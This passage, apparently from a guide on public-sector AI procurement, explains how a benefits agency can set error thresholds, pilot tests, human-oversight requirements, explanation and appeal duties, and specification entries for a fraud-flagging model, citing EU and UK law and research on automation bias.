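The remaining anchor is how bad a wrong flag is compared with a missed error. Call the harm of a wrong flag C_FP, for false positive, and that of a missed error C_FN, for false negative. If an application has probability p of containing an error, flagging it causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p. Leaving it alone causes an expected harm of p × C_FN. Flagging is better when

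(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed error is four times as costly as a wrong flag, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. Other ratios give other thresholds:

| A missed error costs | Flag when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| As much as a wrong flag | 50% |
| Twice as much | 33% |
| Four times as much | 20% |
| Ten times as much | 9% |

The rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing and that the model's scores match observed frequencies. It applies to the least suspicious application the agency flags, not the average one. With a threshold of 0.2, most flagged applications score higher than 0.2, so precision should be well above 20%.

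If nobody chooses a ratio, the software's settings determine it. A threshold of 0.5 weights a missed error and a wrong flag equally. Staffing can also determine the ratio. If investigators have time only for applications with at least a 35% chance of an error, the agency is in effect treating a missed error as 1.9 times as bad as a wrong flag, even if its policy sets the ratio at four.

### Who may set the ratio

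A senior official who answers to a minister or council should set this ratio, rather than a supplier or data scientist, because it determines how many innocent people the agency may trouble for the sake of correct payments. The official should hear from investigators and former applicants before setting it, and should publish the reasons. Officials who find "four to one" abstract can instead ask how many people with sound applications the agency may investigate to find one more error.

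They may need different ratios for overpayments and underpayments. A missed overpayment costs each taxpayer a little, while a wrong flag burdens one person. A missed underpayment hurts the applicant who is owed the money, so a higher ratio is easier to defend there. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also warn that using any ratio assumes the two harms can be weighed on one scale, which is ethically controversial when one of them is a patient's death. An official who rejects the ratio for that reason can set a separate limit on each kind of mistake, but the two limits still imply a trade-off, which the official should examine.

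Disagreement about the exact figure may not matter. The following table compares the caseworkers with two possible models:

| | Flags or referrals | Errors found | Wrong flags | Errors missed | Harm at 1 to 1 | Harm at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 300 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Model A | 800 | 400 | 400 | 300 | 700 | 1,600 |
| Model B | 1,000 | 460 | 540 | 240 | 780 | 1,500 |

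The harm is the number of wrong flags plus the ratio times the number of missed errors. Model B makes 140 more wrong flags than Model A and misses 60 fewer errors, so it does less harm at any ratio above 140 ÷ 60, or about 2.3. Officials who disagree over whether the ratio should be three or six don't need to settle the question to choose between the models, since Model B does less harm at either value.

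### Limits for the benefits agency

The agency nevertheless chooses limits that Model B would fail. A model may flag at most 800 applications a year and must find at least 400 errors among them. The first limit comes from capacity and the second from what caseworkers achieve today. Together they imply a precision of at least 50%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that caseworkers refer every flagged application and no others.

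Model B would use all 1,000 investigations, leaving none for random checks. By ruling it out, the agency accepts finding 60 fewer errors a year so that it can learn how many the model misses. The agency should record this decision, because a later manager will be tempted to reverse it.

The limits also help applicants less than they seem to. Wrong flags fall from 600 to 400, but the agency also picks 200 people at random, and about 193 of them will have sound applications. In total, about 593 people would face a needless investigation, compared with 600 now. Applicants benefit noticeably only if a random check is much lighter than a full investigation.

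The target of finding 400 errors also depends on a domain assumption. If a better form cut the errors to 200 a year, no model could find 400. The specification should state that the target applies while the agency has about 700 errors a year, and say who will recalculate the target when that number changes.

### What a pilot can confirm

Having a limit is of little use if the agency can't find out whether a model meets it. For a rate p and a margin of error m, the number of cases needed is roughly

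n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

where 1.96 is the value for the usual 95% confidence level. To measure a precision of around 50% to within five percentage points, the agency needs 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 385 investigated flags. At 800 flags a year, that takes just under six months.

A group that receives a tenth of the flags has only 80 a year, so the same test takes nearly five years. The agency could know that the model works overall long before it knows whether the model works for that group.

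Missed errors are even harder to measure. If the model finds 400 of the 700 errors, 300 remain among the 9,200 unflagged applications, a rate of about 3.3%. Measuring that rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,200 investigations of people nobody suspects, which is more than investigators can do in a year even if they do nothing else. One percentage point of 9,200 is 92 applications, so the agency would still know only that the model misses between about 210 and 390 errors, and that its recall is between roughly 51% and 66%.

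| Requirement | Cases to investigate | Time needed | What to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 800 flags a year | None | Days, using last year's applications | The limit itself |
| At least half of all flags are right | 385 flagged | Six months | The limit, the sample size and the margin |
| The same for a group with a tenth of the flags | 385 flagged from that group | Nearly five years | A warning level, and a review of individual files |
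| The model misses no more than 300 errors | 1,200 unflagged | Six years at 200 random checks a year | A fixed number of random checks, and a warning level |

A six-month pilot can settle only the first two requirements. For the others, the agency cannot check a pass mark, so it should replace it with a duty it can verify. It might require 200 random checks a year and an inquiry if 12 or more reveal an error. If the model misses 300 errors a year, chance alone would trigger an inquiry about once in 30 years. If it misses 600, an inquiry would follow in about two years out of three.

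The small group would have about 40 flags in the first six months. The agency could require a review if fewer than 14 of them are right. A model that is right half the time for this group would trigger a review in about 2% of such periods, and one that is right only 30% of the time would trigger one in about 70%. The reviewers should read all the group's wrong flags and look for a shared cause, such as a translated document that the software misread, because they can find a fault like that in a handful of files years before it shows up in the statistics.

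Even the test of overall precision needs a rule for close results. If the model's true precision is exactly 50%, a sample of 385 flags will come out below half about as often as above. To be confident that the true figure exceeds 50%, the agency would need to see 55% in the sample, but a model whose true precision is 55% would then fail half the time. The agency has to specify which party bears this risk, or it will have to argue about it with the supplier.

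### Ranges, gates and stop rules

Because of this uncertainty, a range works better than a single pass mark. The agency can set a target of 50% and a floor of 40%. It continues if the result reaches the target and stops if it is below the floor. If the result falls between the two, a named official may allow one extension and must give written reasons.

Several small decisions are also safer than one large one at the end. Giunchiglia and colleagues note that unrealistic expectations may come to light only when developers test the model, and that going back costs more the later it happens. The agency could divide the project into *staged gates*, points at which it must decide whether to pay for the next step:

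| Gate | Evidence | Continue | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | 500 closed investigations, of which 200 found an error | A simple model rules out at least 120 of the 300 sound applications and loses at most 10 of the 200 errors | It rules out fewer than 60 at the same loss |
| Test before use | A later year's applications, which developers have not seen | At most 800 flags, and at least half of those with a known answer are right | Fewer than 40% are right after two attempts |
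| Three months of use | The first 200 investigated flags | At least 100 are right | Fewer than 80 are right |
| Six months of use | 385 investigated flags | At least 193 are right | Fewer than 154 are right |

The figures for the feasibility study follow from the final limits. Over a full year, a model that passes the study would remove 240 of the caseworkers' 600 wrong referrals and lose 20 of the 400 errors they find. That leaves 740 flags, so the model can raise 60 more and must find 20 errors with them among the applications that caseworkers did not refer. This looks achievable because those applications contain 300 errors, but the study can't confirm it because it includes only cases that caseworkers already suspected.

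The gate after three months is an early *stop rule*. If fewer than 80 of 200 investigated flags are correct, the project ends unless someone with authority overrules the result in public. A bad model with a true precision of 35% would fail this test about nine times in ten, while a good one with a true precision of 50% would fail about once in 500.

A stop rule also has to limit the number of attempts. On a test with 100 flags, a model with a true precision of 45% reaches 50% about 18% of the time. If the supplier may try three such models on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%, although none is good enough. Reusing the same test data lets developers gradually adjust their models to it, so the agency should keep the data to itself and release only the result.

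*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposes a procedure to keep results from reshaping the goal. Researchers define the problem in writing before they train a model, then record the details of the finished model before they test it. They may revise the first document after training, but the changes are visible. Similarly, the agency could file its error limits with its auditors before the supplier receives any data, and attach a dated reason to every later change.

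Software can automate part of the first gate. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* lists the ability to judge what performance is achievable before making commitments as one of the skills analysts now need. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) presents a tool for this, which takes a dataset and a target accuracy, estimates the highest accuracy any model could reach on those data, and labels the target realistic or unrealistic. Its designers warn that the answer can be wrong, and that a false "realistic" can be very costly. The agency would also need the tool to use a measure other than accuracy, since a model can reach 93% accuracy by flagging nobody.

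### Trying a ready-made model first

A feasibility study used to require developers to collect labels and train a model. An agency can now start with a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, which needs only written instructions. The agency could have the model compare the stated rent with the lease in each of the 500 closed files and see within days how many of the known errors it finds. Because nobody has trained the model on those files, the agency can set aside a few for refining the instructions and use the rest for testing.

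Such a trial can also change what people expect. On another part of the Brazilian project, the team built a prototype on commercial models to sort proposals for a national climate plan. The ministry agreed with the prototype's themes, according to a single interviewee, and the team then treated that output as the minimum its own models had to match. This gave the team a target it knew was achievable, but the prototype was in tension with a policy of not tying the platform to ready-made commercial products.

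A target set this way reflects what the technology can do rather than what applicants should have to accept. If the ready-made model reaches 45% precision, the agency has learned that its 50% requirement is probably not unrealistic, but it has no reason to lower it. A poor result is weaker evidence of what is achievable, because better instructions or a specially trained model might raise precision considerably.

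The trial needs a legal basis like any other feasibility study, and the agency must know where the supplier would send the files. The agency should also record the exact version it tested, since the supplier may replace the model before the project goes live. The sample sizes stay the same, because confirming a precision of 50% takes 385 flags however the model was made.

### Why a test score may not last

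One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees described models that did well in development but were useless once deployed. The client had also used the training data to monitor the staff who entered them, so the staff had entered whatever satisfied the incentive system. The agency could create the same problem if it judged investigators by the number of errors they found. Investigators might then record trivial slips as material errors, and a model that learned to predict those labels would pass its test without improving any payments.

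Because of selective labels, the agency's test before use is also likely to overstate the model's precision. Most flagged applications with a known outcome had already looked suspicious to a caseworker, and those that only the model finds suspicious probably contain errors less often. Precision may therefore drop as soon as investigators start checking every flag, even if the applicants have not changed.

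Precision can fall further if the form or applicants' behaviour later changes, or if the model is retrained on the cases it flagged. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the feedback loops such retraining can create as far as possible.

Vogelsang and Borg recommend separating *expected* performance, which developers can check immediately after training, from *desired* performance, which nobody can check until the system is in use. The agency should write both into its specification, using expected performance to judge whether the supplier has delivered and desired performance to judge whether the agency may keep using the model. Desired performance depends partly on people outside the supplier's control, such as caseworkers and applicants.

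## Specifying what people must do around the model

The agency set its error limits on the simplifying assumption that caseworkers refer every flagged application. In practice, a caseworker reads the file and can dismiss the flag. Suppose the model only just meets its limits, with 800 flags a year, of which 400 are right. What happens to applicants then depends on the caseworkers:

| What caseworkers do | Flags dismissed | Referrals | Errors found | Wrong referrals |
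|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every flag | 0 | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Dismiss flags at random | 220 | 580 | 290 | 290 |
| Recognise half of the wrong flags and dismiss 20 right ones by mistake | 220 | 580 | 380 | 200 |

The model is the same in every row, so its test results alone cannot show whether the system is acceptable. Caseworkers who recognise wrong flags spare 200 people a needless investigation but miss 20 errors. If a missed error is four times as bad as a wrong referral, the benefit outweighs the harm. Yet the agency would find only 380 errors, fewer than the 400 it required the model to find. It therefore needs one set of limits for flags and another for referrals.

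The harm of a wrong referral also depends on the procedure that follows, above all on whether payments continue.

### What the law requires of human oversight

*Article 14* of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes in full, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

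Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to make human oversight possible, while the deployer assigns the people who carry it out, so a provider could comply even if no caseworker ever dismissed a flag. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes this division of responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric. The Act requires separate checks by two people only for remote biometric identification, and even then EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border authorities.

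Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A benefits agency will usually need such a law. Police forces in the EU follow a separate directive, whose Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that harm people unless a law allows them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention.

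In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed a gap in this protection by treating a credit score as a decision in itself. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its clients made the decisions. The judges noted that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

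That reasoning fits a national office that scores applicants for dozens of municipalities better than an agency that runs its own model. The benefits agency holds both the score and the file, so a court would probably look at what its caseworkers add. If they add nothing, the agency needs a law that authorises automated referrals and lets applicants obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the result.

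The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million because software had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Even drivers whose accounts were deactivated only temporarily lost their income from Uber during that time. Uber has appealed. An agency that let a model's flag suspend payments until a caseworker had time to review the case would be taking a similar risk.

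The law may also change. In October, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed a position on amending data protection rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

The United Kingdom has already replaced its version of Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), fully in force since 5 February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by machine if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use special categories of data, such as health. Public Law Project objected in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the change removed an existing right for all other decisions.

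The British rules for police are similar but cover only adverse effects. They also let a force withhold the safeguards, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation, if it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define the phrase, but ministers may do so for particular cases. The ICO, the data protection regulator, proposed criteria in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). In every case, a person should review the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the outcome. Occasional spot checks are not enough. The ICO's successor, the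 Information Commission, still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in the report *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026).

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in Britain, explains that human review has two legal functions. It helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is a compliance task in its own right. An agency that adds a reviewer only to escape the stricter rules for solely automated decisions may end up with neither a lawful procedure nor a useful check.

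### Whether officials catch a model's mistakes

All these rules depend on people being able to notice when a system is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 human oversight policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require. Green argued that the policies also give flawed systems a false legitimacy, because an agency can point to the official who signed off. He proposed that agencies be required to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

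*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) supports this concern. In its experiments, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, others from one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, they said that they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the advice.

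Training does not eliminate automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's recommendations available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The study was small and tested doctors on invented cases rather than caseworkers with real applicants, but a public body can copy its design.

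There is also evidence that officials improve on a model. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the child welfare tool in Allegheny County, which had displayed wrong scores for some families because of a technical fault. Call screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had information from the caller that the tool did not use.

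*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) studied the same county. If the tool had decided alone, the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points. The workers' decisions reduced that gap to nine points, although this does not show that more of the decisions were right.

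Officials do not always defer to software. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found that they did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. The experiment ran shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful than officials elsewhere.

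Two studies of American courts suggest that whether a person decides better than an algorithm depends on the person. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk assessment in randomly selected cases. The assessment did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, but following the assessment alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares many bail judges and finds that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

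The benefits agency can't assume that its caseworkers are among the 10%. The Allegheny case suggests giving them information the model lacks, for example through a telephone call with the applicant, and then measuring whether their decisions improve.

### Turning "meaningful oversight" into requirements

An agency can test oversight cheaply or well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the agency appointed a reviewer and held a training course, but the doctors in Pakistan would have passed that test. The agency could use the following requirements, each of which can succeed on paper and fail in practice:

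| Requirement | Fit criterion | How it can fail in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers have enough time for each flag. | Managers schedule 30 minutes per flag and give nobody more than four flags a day. | A file stays open for 30 minutes while the caseworker answers email. |
| Caseworkers see what they need to judge a flag. | In a test on 20 files, they find the conflicting entries and the original documents within a minute. | They read only the highlighted entries and miss the letter that explains the difference. |
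| Caseworkers may depart from the model in both directions. | Dismissing a flag takes no more steps than referring, and they can refer an unflagged application. | Managers ask for an explanation only when somebody dismisses a flag. |
| Caseworkers recognise wrong flags. | Each year they dismiss at least 35 of 50 invented wrong flags and refer at least 35 of 50 invented right ones. | They recognise the invented applicants, or the mistakes are easier than real ones. |
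| Managers notice when review becomes routine. | A review starts if caseworkers dismiss fewer than 10 or more than 100 of a quarter's 200 flags. | Caseworkers dismiss a few flags at random to stay within the range. |

The 30-minute figure should come from a trial that records how long experienced caseworkers need to read flagged files without time pressure. At 800 flags a year, the reviews would take 400 hours, or 20 hours for each of the 20 caseworkers. If managers cannot free up those hours, they will know before buying the model that the reviews will not happen.

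Authority is the hardest of these to inspect, because it depends on what caseworkers expect to happen to them if they dismiss a flag. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises the British regulator's advice that reviewers need to be confident they will face no penalty for overriding a system. The agency could leave dismissed flags out of staff appraisals and ask caseworkers in an anonymous survey whether they have ever referred an application only to avoid trouble. Some will also worry about being blamed for dismissing a flag that later proves right. A written assurance that they won't be blamed helps only if managers keep to it after the first such case.

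*Seeded test cases* are invented applications that the agency mixes into the normal queue, as the researchers did with the doctors' diagnoses. Some of the flags must be right, since otherwise a caseworker could score full marks by dismissing every one. The agency can copy the mistakes in the wrong flags from real ones that earlier investigations uncovered, changing the personal details. A group of caseworkers who judge 80% of the wrong flags correctly would miss the target of 35 out of 50 in about 3% of years, while a group who guessed would reach it in about 0.3%. Five cases per caseworker a year are enough to assess the group but too few to rank individuals, and the agency should promise staff not to use the results that way.

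The *override rate*, the share of flags that caseworkers dismiss, is the easiest figure to collect but also the easiest to misread. Caseworkers who dismissed flags at random had the same override rate, 27.5%, as those who recognised half of the wrong ones. A very low rate may mean automation bias, but it may also mean that nobody can recognise a wrong flag without documents that only an investigator can request. In that case the human check adds little, whoever does it, and the agency should move it to after the documents arrive or stop relying on it as a safeguard.

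To tell good dismissals from random ones, the agency has to check flags that caseworkers dismissed. In a yearly check of 50 randomly chosen dismissals, investigators would find about 25 errors if caseworkers had been dismissing flags at random, and about five if they had been recognising wrong flags. As with other random checks, investigators should ask for a single document where possible.

Skills can also fade. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of those done without the AI afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop. The agency could have each caseworker judge 20 applications a year before seeing the model's output, and compare the results over time.

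The supplier's software can provide the logs and screens for this, but what caseworkers do remains an assumption, so a named manager should be responsible for the time and the assurances.

### Explanations, reasons and evidence

People use "explanation" for three things a public body has to produce for different readers. A caseworker needs to know why the model flagged an application to judge whether the flag was right. The applicant needs to know why the agency doubts the application and what would resolve those doubts. A court needs proof of what happened, which may include material that would mean nothing to the applicant.

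In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people subject to a solely automated decision have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit company told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied even suggested that she was creditworthy.

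Sending a formula or describing every step of the calculation does not satisfy that right, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The duty to explain applies even when the system is complicated. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

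The benefits agency owes explanations even if its caseworkers make the decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to ask the deployer of most listed systems about the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant and adverse way. Many countries' administrative law requires reasons as well. The agency might write one requirement for each reader:

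| Reader | Requirement | Fit criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | The screen identifies the entries that caused the flag. | When a tester corrects those entries in 50 flagged files and runs the model again, the flag disappears in at least 48. |
| Applicant | The letter gives the caseworker's reasons for the referral and says what evidence would answer them. | After one reading, at least 18 of 20 recent applicants can name the document they should send. |
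| Court | The agency can reconstruct every referral. | For ten old referrals drawn at random, an employee who did not handle them reproduces the score and finds the caseworker's notes within five working days. |

The test for caseworkers guards against explanations that sound plausible but have little to do with the score. Software can produce a sentence about rent for a flag that came from the number of attachments. Correcting the rent and running the model again would expose this. The test can still give the wrong result when several entries would each have been enough to cause the flag, so a tester should read the two or more failures before assuming that the software is at fault.

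A letter to the applicant should give the caseworker's actual reason, which may differ from what was on the screen. If the model flagged the rent but the caseworker referred the application because of an undeclared bank account, the letter should cite the bank account. The agency can check a sample of letters against the caseworkers' notes. It would fail this check if caseworkers selected a standard reason for every file, even if every letter was easy to understand.

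To explain a decision in court, the agency needs a record of the exact model version, the data as they stood on the day, the score, the threshold, what the caseworker saw, and what the caseworker did and why. It cannot recreate these later if the supplier has replaced the model or an updated address has overwritten the old one. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) similarly recommends systems with an audit trail of the key decision points. Because these records contain a lot of personal data, the agency should set a deletion date after the last possible appeal.

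### Contest and correction

An explanation is of little use to an applicant who has nowhere to send a reply. Under the GDPR, an organisation must respond to a request for human intervention or for the correction of personal data within one month. It can take up to two months more for complex or numerous requests, but it has to tell the person why within the first month. The British draft guidance applies the same limits to challenges against automated decisions. National law sets the deadlines for formal appeals, and the agency can set shorter ones for everything it controls:

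| Step | Time limit | Fit criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The agency sends the reasons and explains how to object. | On the day of the referral | Every referral in the log has a letter with the same date. |
| The applicant objects by telephone, by post or online. | At least 28 days, and longer for good reason | Testers lodge an objection through each channel without help. |
| A caseworker who did not make the referral reviews it, with any new evidence. | Ten working days after the objection | In every file, the reviewer is a different person and has recorded a view on the new evidence. |
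| The agency gives its answer and explains how to appeal to a court or tribunal. | One month after the objection at the latest | No answer is late unless the applicant received a notice of extension within that month. |
| The agency corrects the record wherever it sent a copy. | Five working days after the answer | A search for ten corrected entries finds the old value in no system still in use. |

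Until the review is finished, payments should continue and no other department should receive the flag. The reviewer must be able to end the investigation without asking the person who started it. The agency should still keep the old value for the courts, in a locked archive that neither caseworkers nor the model can use.

An agency could meet all five deadlines while its reviewers confirmed every referral after a glance at the file. The share of objections that succeed is some evidence of how well reviewers are working, but a low share may mean that referrals are sound, and a high share may mean that caseworkers are careless. The ICO's draft advises organisations to treat frequent changes on review as a possible sign of a fault in the system. The agency could also have a lawyer from outside the department read 20 rejected objections a year and decide each one afresh.

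Most people with a valid objection may never make one, especially if they read the form in a second language or are afraid of losing their benefit. When an objection succeeds, the agency should therefore look for others with the same problem. If the software misread one translated lease, the specification could give the agency 20 working days to find every flag based on a translated lease, review those files and write to everyone affected, including people who had not objected.

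## Writing the specification and binding a supplier to it

The agency now has dozens of requirements, from a limit of 800 flags a year to a deadline for answering objections. To hold a supplier to them, it must write each one so that a tester who attended none of the meetings could check it and would know what happens if the system fails.

### What a complete entry contains

Researchers have not settled on a format for specifying learned systems. Breda, Valle and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems*, found 23 relevant studies. Most of the approaches in them adapted older techniques such as goal models, and none dealt specifically with public bodies.

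The requirements standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 is a reasonable starting point, although it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. It lists qualities that every requirement should have. For example, a requirement should be singular, because a system can meet one half of "fast and fair" and fail the other. It should be verifiable, so that someone can show whether the system meets it. It should also be feasible, which is hard to establish before anyone has trained a model. Until then, the agency can mark the requirement "feasibility unknown" and name the gate at which it will find out.

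The standard also warns against terms such as "user-friendly", "significant" and "if possible". Laws contain many of them because legislators have to cover systems not yet built. The AI Act's phrase "to the best extent possible" should therefore go in an entry's source field, where lawyers can interpret it, and not in the statement that a supplier has to meet.

The agency's entries have eight fields. Test data has a field of its own because a model can pass on one set of applications and fail on another. The first example comes from a legal constraint:

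| Field | Vague version | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The system must be fair. | When it scores a year's applications, the system shall not flag one sex at more than 1.25 times the rate of the other. |
| Source | Equality law | The ban on indirect sex discrimination in the national equality act, in the version of 1 January 2027 |
| Interpretation | Treat everyone equally. | A gap in flagging rates is a warning sign, and a small gap does not prove compliance. Lawyers compare all applicants, because comparing only people with the same working hours could hide discrimination. |
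| Rationale | Fairness is one of our values. | More women than men work part-time, and a model could learn to treat part-time earnings as suspicious. |
| Fit criterion | Regular bias checks | The higher rate divided by the lower is at most 1.25. With 5,000 women, 5,000 men and 800 flags, neither sex may receive more than 444. |
| Test data | Representative data | Last year's 10,000 applications, which the supplier has never seen |
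| Owner | The project team | Head of legal services |
| Action on failure | Take appropriate measures. | Nobody uses the model until a lawyer has found the cause and the director has either approved a written justification or accepted a corrected model. |

A supplier could satisfy the vague version with almost any model, for instance by showing that its accuracy is the same for both sexes. Every field in the vague version is also filled in, so a manager who checks only for completeness would approve it.

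The ethical entry puts into practice the agency's decision not to investigate people over errors that its own form made likely:

| Field | Vague version | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The system should be considerate towards applicants. | If household income is the only inconsistency in an application, the system shall block a referral until a caseworker has recorded a telephone call with the applicant, or three attempts on different days. |
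| Source | Our ethical principles | The director's decision in the Value Register |
| Interpretation | Use common sense. | The decision covers only the household income question, which former applicants found confusing. Asking for documents counts as investigating. |
| Rationale | People matter. | A short call can clear up a misread question, while an investigation can feel like an accusation. |
| Fit criterion | Staff receive guidance. | The software blocks all 50 test referrals that lack a record of calls and none of the 50 that have one. |
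| Test data | Typical examples | 100 invented applications with no inconsistency except household income |
| Owner | Everyone | Head of casework |
| Action on failure | Learn lessons. | The supplier corrects the software before release. If the fault appears later, the agency withdraws the affected referrals and calls the applicants. |

This entry covers only the software. A caseworker could still log a call that never took place, so the agency needs a separate entry that makes a manager, not the supplier, responsible for checking real files.

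The organisational entry comes from the number of investigators:

| Field | Vague version | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The system must not overload staff. | At a fixed threshold, the system shall flag no more than 800 of a year's 10,000 applications. |
| Source | Management | The 2027 staffing plan, which pays for 1,000 investigations |
| Interpretation | A manageable number | Investigators keep 200 places for random checks. An application that the system scores twice counts once. |
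| Rationale | Efficiency | With more flags, a queue would form and applicants would wait longer for an answer. |
| Fit criterion | Positive feedback from staff | At most 800 flags at the threshold that the supplier has proposed in writing |
| Test data | A pilot | Last year's 10,000 applications |
| Owner | The IT department | Head of investigations, who can ask the finance director for more staff |
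| Action on failure | Adjust the settings. | The supplier may propose one higher threshold, at which the model must also pass every other test. |

The number of applications is a domain assumption. If 12,000 people apply next year, the same threshold will produce about 960 flags, and investigators will fall behind even though the supplier delivered what the agency ordered. The owner therefore has to watch the number of applications as well as the number of flags.

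### Traceability and the assurance case

Once there are a hundred such entries, people lose track of how they fit together. Traceability links each law to a requirement, a test and a result, so an engineer can follow the links to find duties that nobody has tested. The engineer can also trace each feature back to its source to find features that nobody asked for, such as a screen that ranks landlords by their tenants' scores.

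A link between a law and a test shows only that somebody connected them. An engineer can link the ban on discrimination to a test of overall accuracy, and the record will look complete even though that test doesn't check for discrimination. Language models may make such mistakes more common. Of the 15 practitioners whom Lai and colleagues surveyed, 12 would let AI draft requirements and 10 would let it write test cases. If the same model does both, it can repeat the same misreading of the law in the requirement and its test. A lawyer should therefore approve the links between laws and tests.

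An *assurance case* adds the reasoning. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use in a particular setting, with evidence for each claim. Engineers developed the method for hazardous industries, where they call it a safety case. One branch of the agency's case might look like this:

- **Claim:** The model will not increase the number of people with sound applications who face an investigation.
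  - **Evidence:** In the test before use, half of 800 flags were right. With the random checks, that means about 593 needless investigations a year, compared with 600 now.
  - **Assumption:** Caseworkers refer every flagged application.
  - **Doubt:** The test relied on applications that had already looked suspicious to someone, so precision may be lower in use.

This branch shows that every entry in the list could pass its test while the agency investigated more innocent people than before. If precision falls by one percentage point, to 49%, the total rises to 601 and the claim is false. At 40%, the minimum at which the agency's gates would still let the project continue with an official's permission, the total rises to 673. The agency must therefore raise the minimum, reduce the random checks, or show that caseworkers dismiss enough wrong flags to make up the difference.

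An assurance case can also persuade people of something untrue. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. The agency should pay someone outside the project to look for flaws in its argument, and should record the doubts that remain.

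### What impact assessments contribute

An impact assessment can supply both requirements and doubts, depending on when the agency does it:

| Assessment | When | What the public body does |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment, under the GDPR | Before high-risk processing of personal data begins | Describes the processing, justifies its necessity and plans how to reduce the risks |
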